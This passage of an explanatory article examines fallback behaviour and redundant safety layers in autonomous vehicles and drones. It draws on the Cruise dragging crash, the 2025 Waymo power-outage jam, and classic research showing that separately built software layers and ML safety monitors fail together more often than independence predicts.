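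The manoeuvre was meant to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman objects that the name overstates the safety of that state, because the remaining risk may not be minimal. In this case, reaching that state was also dangerous because a person was under the car, even though a car parked at the roadside is a reasonable recovery set. Fallback-Safe MPC prepares its fallback while the state estimate is still good, whereas Cruise's car chose its fallback after the collision, using a position that was already wrong.

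California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging. Cruise then paused its driving operations nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Cruise announced that it had updated the software "to address the underlying issues", but did not explain in the announcement how the new post-collision rules work.

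Koopman recommends that a car locate all nearby pedestrians, including any underneath it, before it moves after a crash. Koopman also suggests that Cruise may have originally designed its cars to clear traffic lanes quickly because robotaxis had drawn criticism for repeatedly blocking streets in San Francisco.

### Waymo, 2025: an overloaded fallback

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across the city. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m., according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that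 five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his home and his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes an outage in which some of the company's cars waited so long at dark traffic signals that they added to the congestion. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns to cross, but sometimes a car first asks for confirmation that its choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution, and they had worked during smaller outages. In this outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them.

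In most cases, the cars detected the dark signals and the four-way-stop rule worked. The weak point was the number of people available to confirm the cars' decisions. Waymo's account does not give the number of confirmation requests, the size of the remote team or the waiting times. It also does not specify what triggers a request, whether that trigger is learned or hand-written, or what a car does if no reply comes. The driving software presumably kept control of each car while it waited, but the account does not confirm this.

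A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose a remote team can answer ten requests a minute. If eight arrive each minute, hardly any car has to wait. If an outage raises the rate to twelve, the backlog grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front of the queue. The team is as quick and accurate as before, so a test in which one car meets one dark signal would not reveal the problem.

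On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so a company can staff for the usual number of requests plus some reserve. But a power failure can cause many cars to need help at once. AESOP would have a similar weakness if many machines shared one language model, because simultaneous alarms from a whole fleet could delay the model's replies beyond AESOP's time limit.

Some waiting robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis during the outage, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, so a correct answer for one car may be useless until another has moved. This is difficult to manage if remote staff deal with each car separately.

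As the outage continued, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, instructed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This second fallback applied to the whole fleet and did not require a separate decision about each junction.

Waymo then began updating its software so that every car receives information about regional power failures and can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of confirmation requests, because one message can inform the whole fleet. But all the cars then depend on the same message, so a late or mistaken one could cause errors across the fleet at once. Waymo also said it would revise its confirmation rules to suit its current scale, and update its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters.

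### When a car should wait for a person

All three companies relied on people when the software was not enough, but gave them very different amounts of time. In Tempe, the braking delay left the employee one second to take over. Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash assumes that drivers take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to a hazard they expect, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. An alert at the start of the delay would therefore probably have come too late even for an attentive driver. In such an emergency, a person can act as the fallback only if they notice the danger before the software does.

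Cruise's robotaxi stopped for only 0.05 seconds before moving again, but remote staff could see and hear what had happened within about five seconds. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation before moving again could have prevented the dragging. In the Waymo outage, however, waiting for confirmation caused the trouble.

The two cases call for different rules because waiting has different consequences in each. After a collision with a pedestrian, moving the car may cause an irreversible injury, while leaving it in place may block a lane. Such collisions are also rare, so requests for help after them are unlikely to form a queue on their own. The car should stay put until someone has checked, however long that takes. At a dark traffic signal, the car can already follow a reasonable rule, which is to treat the junction as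 a four-way stop, and a long wait obstructs other people, including emergency services. If the request for help had a time limit, the car could then cross under that rule, or park if its sensors cannot establish that the way is clear.

These rules still interact if the same people handle both kinds of request. During a city-wide outage, a request from a car with a person underneath could queue behind requests from a hundred cars waiting at junctions. Staying still would prevent further dragging, but the injured person would need someone to call an ambulance. Remote centres therefore need to answer collisions before routine confirmations and keep some staff free for them, even when many other cars are waiting.

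## How likely both layers are to fail together

Waymo's remote staff fell behind because one power failure caused many cars to request help at once. A single cause can also make the safety layers inside one machine fail together. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates, as Mobileye does for its two perception systems, can therefore make joint misses look far rarer than they are.

The chance that both layers miss a dangerous case is the first layer's miss rate multiplied by the second layer's miss rate on the cases the first layer missed. But engineers usually test each layer separately, on all dangerous cases. Multiplying those rates gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other.

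### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program without communicating, their versions would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separating the teams is not enough. They define the difficulty *θ* of a situation as the proportion of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail in that situation.

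In any one situation, two programs chosen at random fail independently, so both fail with probability *θ*². Over all the situations that occur in use, the probability of a joint failure is the average of *θ*², which equals

(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

The squared average is the estimate that assumes the layers fail independently. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between situations. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally difficult.

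Suppose that each of the drone's two layers fails with probability 0.001 in 99% of situations and 0.5 in the remaining 1%, such as dense fog. Each layer's average failure rate is 0.00599, or about 6 in 1,000. Squaring this gives 36 joint failures per million situations. The true figure is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025,

or about 2,500 per million, which is 70 times the independent estimate. About 83% of one layer's failures happen in fog, where the other layer fails half the time.

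Layers that work in different ways may find different situations difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the argument to this case. If *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the difficulties for the two methods, the probability of a joint failure is

(average of *θ*₁) × (average of *θ*₂) + covariance of *θ*₁ and *θ*₂.

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be difficult for both layers, and negative if one layer's difficult situations tend to be easy for the other. The table uses the failure rates from the fog example but varies how much the two layers' difficult situations overlap.

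| Share of one layer's difficult situations that are also difficult for the other | Joint failures per million | Compared with the independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,501 | 70 times |
| 50% | 1,256 | 35 times |
| 10% | 260 | 7 times |
| 1% (the overlap expected by chance) | 36 | The same |
| 0% | 11 | A third |

Even a 10% overlap makes the estimate that assumes independence badly wrong. Combining hand-written rules with a learned monitor should reduce the overlap, because low sun can blind a camera without affecting a braking rule that uses lidar. But dense fog impairs both sensors, and two outputs of one neural network can share the faults of its encoder. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that nobody can currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also point out that a second layer very different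 from the first can still be a poor choice if it is much less reliable.

These formulas describe averages over all the layers that engineers might have built. The same kind of formula applies to the two layers they did build, and they can check it by recording both layers' results on the same cases. The runway tests by Dario and colleagues (2026) allow this check for a rule-based and a learned monitor. Of the images that the vision network got wrong, the rule-based monitor missed 77% and the learned monitor missed 80%. If these misses were independent, 62% of the errors would have gotten past both monitors, and the actual figure was 63%.

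That is close to what independent failures would produce, but when both monitors miss so many errors, dependence can't raise the joint miss rate much. The rule-based monitor missed 77% of errors, so the joint rate could not have exceeded 77% even if the learned monitor had missed all the same ones. Dependence can have a much larger effect when misses are rare. If each monitor missed one error in 1,000, both would miss one in a million if their failures were independent, but one in 1,000 if they always missed the same errors.

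Two learned layers may be much further from independence. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, roughly the lowest value in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, two layers that each failed once in 1,000 cases would fail together about once in 2,000 cases, compared with once in a million if their errors were independent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program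 that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right results in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that at least two would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Other programmers overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

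Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of running several versions of a program side by side, disputed the result, as did some of his former students. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, even though faults that look unrelated can make two programs fail on the same input.

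A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later repeated the analysis with 20 programs, written by a process closer to the one the critics recommended. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Redundancy still helped in the original experiment. On average, a single program failed in about 700 cases per million. When three programs voted, a majority failed in about 40 cases per million on average, compared with about one if their failures had been independent. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

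The cost of writing several versions used to discourage people from using the method. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have started experimenting with them. Lower cost does not solve the problem of shared difficulty, and versions written by one model may also share that model's mistakes.

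### A layer that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplying probabilities is safe. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

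Let *p* be the probability that the complex system fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and let *q* be the probability that the simple system has any fault that could make it fail. The proof cautiously assumes that a simple system with a fault fails every time the complex one does. The reactor then fails to shut down when needed only if the complex system fails on that occasion and the simple system has a fault.

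Whether the simple system has a fault is fixed when engineers build it. If *p* and *q* are known, a failure of the complex system therefore gives no information about whether the simple one has a fault. The probability that both fail is then at most *p* × *q*, with no covariance to estimate. This differs from Eckhardt and Lee's case because *q* is the probability that a fault exists, whereas their formula uses how often each program fails.

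In practice, assessors have only estimates of *p* and *q*, and one misunderstanding could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* that a common cause defeats both systems, which gives a bound of

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*.

Suppose the drone's advanced controller would hit an obstacle on one approach in 1,000 without protection, and assessors put the chance of any fault in the braking rule or the baseline controller at 1%. With Littlewood and Rushby's suggested value of 0.00001 for *C*, the bound is about

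0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or one collision in 50,000 approaches. Half of this comes from *C*, so even a flawless proof of the braking rule could only halve it.

The 1% is the chance that the braking rule has a fault, not the share of approaches on which it fails. Leaving common causes aside, a rule without a fault would prevent every collision, while a rule with one might prevent none. Over a million approaches, the fleet would therefore have either no collisions (a 99% chance) or up to 1,000 (a 1% chance). The average of ten matters to an insurer covering many different designs, but a company with one design will experience one outcome or the other.

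An Airbus A340 incident in 2005 shows how a common cause of failure can arise. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The active fuel computer was giving correct commands to the pumps, but a fault kept the commands from reaching them. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. This condition made the otherwise independent warning depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers added it to avoid false alarms.

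### Hazards the rules leave out

A rule envelope can be considered possibly perfect only with respect to a stated kind of failure. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as never having a critical failure, which is stricter than meeting a written specification. If a critical failure means hitting an obstacle while the sensors and brakes work within their assumed limits, a verified braking rule may well be perfect. But if it means any serious damage during landing, the rule is certainly imperfect, because it permits landing on a burning pad. In that case *q* is 1, and the bound is no better than the advanced controller's own failure rate.

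The calculation therefore has to separate the hazards that the rules cover from those they leave out. Suppose 95% of the advanced controller's dangerous mistakes involve obstacles and 5% involve hazards that nobody listed, such as fires. Ignoring *C*, the bound per million approaches is

950 × 0.01 + 50 × 1 = 59.5.

Reducing the chance of a fault in the braking rule from 1% to 0.01% lowers this figure only from 59.5 to about 50. Adding a learned monitor that caught 90% of the unlisted hazards would instead lower it to 14.5. The 90% must be the monitor's catch rate on hazards where the controller fails, because a monitor may do much better on fires that the controller's own vision network would have recognised.

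A neural network cannot serve as the possibly perfect layer, because nobody could plausibly claim that it never misses. For listed hazards, the drone's makers can multiply the controller's failure rate by the chance that the rule is faulty. For unlisted hazards, the monitor is the only protection, so the makers need to know how often its misses coincide with the controller's mistakes.

Littlewood and Rushby argue that *q* should not cover how likely it is that the engineers chose the right thing to check. A measured quantity may indicate danger well in some cases and badly in others, so its accuracy is a matter of reliability rather than perfection.

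On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a software monitor treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset part of the electronics. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented this.

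### What a monitor adds to the whole machine

Miss rates count errors, but some errors are harmless, and a needless alarm can cause harm. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring three effects of the monitor on the whole machine. Safety gain is how much the monitor reduces harm, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the loss of useful work.

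The researchers tested the measures on a simulated car with a neural network that detects pedestrians. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while they degraded the camera image, for example with smoke or glare. The monitor stopped the car for the rest of the run if image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

| What the researchers counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
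|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard with little downside when measured by the detector's errors, but in the driving simulation it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The simulated car stopped instantly after an alarm and never restarted, so these results exaggerate both the accidents an alarm prevents and the driving time lost.

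A second test used 420 aerial images to choose emergency landing sites for a drone. The monitor examined each proposed site more closely and rejected any that seemed to contain a road or building. It reduced the hazard by about 80% as measured by unsafe sites, but by about a third as measured by the safety of the site where the drone finally landed. Rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with no better option than opening its parachute where it was. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, cites further evidence that tests of single components are too optimistic. Simulations of the whole system revealed safety violations that those tests had missed.

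A monitor's value also depends on which mistakes the controller still makes. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. They found that training the controller further could make the monitor less effective. In some cases the controller became safer when judged without the monitor, but the car as a whole became less safe.

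An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the original controller makes 100 dangerous mistakes over a given distance and the monitor catches 90, leaving 10 accidents. Retraining cuts the mistakes to 40, mostly by removing obvious ones that the monitor would have caught, but it also introduces a few subtle new ones. If the monitor now catches 25 of the 40, accidents rise from 10 to 15 even though the controller makes fewer mistakes.

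The monitor's miss rate has risen from 10% to 37.5% even though nobody changed the monitor. Engineers therefore have to measure the miss rate again after each change to the controller. They can also keep improving the monitor. *EvoEye* (2026) describes a learned driving monitor that developers refine with more simulated scenarios.

### How much testing a rare joint failure needs

If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/*n*, so Littlewood and colleagues give 4,600 trials for the same rate and 46,000 for one in 10,000.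 They report that engineers completed a test of this kind for Sizewell B's shutdown software.

To show that each of two safety layers misses fewer than one dangerous case in 10,000, engineers need 30,000 dangerous cases without a miss by either. If the layers fail independently, multiplying the two limits gives one joint miss in 100 million. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 300 million dangerous cases, so engineers who multiply are assuming independence instead of running those tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

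Detecting strong dependence takes far fewer trials than confirming that joint failures are rare. In the fog example, the two layers fail together in 0.25% of situations, so 1,200 trials have a 95% chance of including at least one joint failure. Confirming the estimate of 36 per million, which assumes independence, would take about 84,000 trials without a joint failure. If engineers suspect fog and test only in fog, where both layers fail in a quarter of cases, 11 trials are enough for a 95% chance of seeing a joint failure. They can then multiply the joint failure rate in fog by how often fog occurs to get fog's contribution to the overall rate. This only works for conditions that somebody thinks to test. A distribution shift that makes fog more common also raises the overall rate, even if neither layer changes.

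Because a correction can introduce a new fault, Littlewood and colleagues recommend the cautious approach of treating a changed program as new and counting only the trials since the change. If one landing approach in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting 3,000 dangerous cases in ordinary service takes 30 million approaches. Under this approach to testing, a company that retrains its drones' vision network every month would have to collect those cases again each month. It could do so in simulation, but the result would be only as good as the simulator's reproduction of the conditions in which both layers fail.
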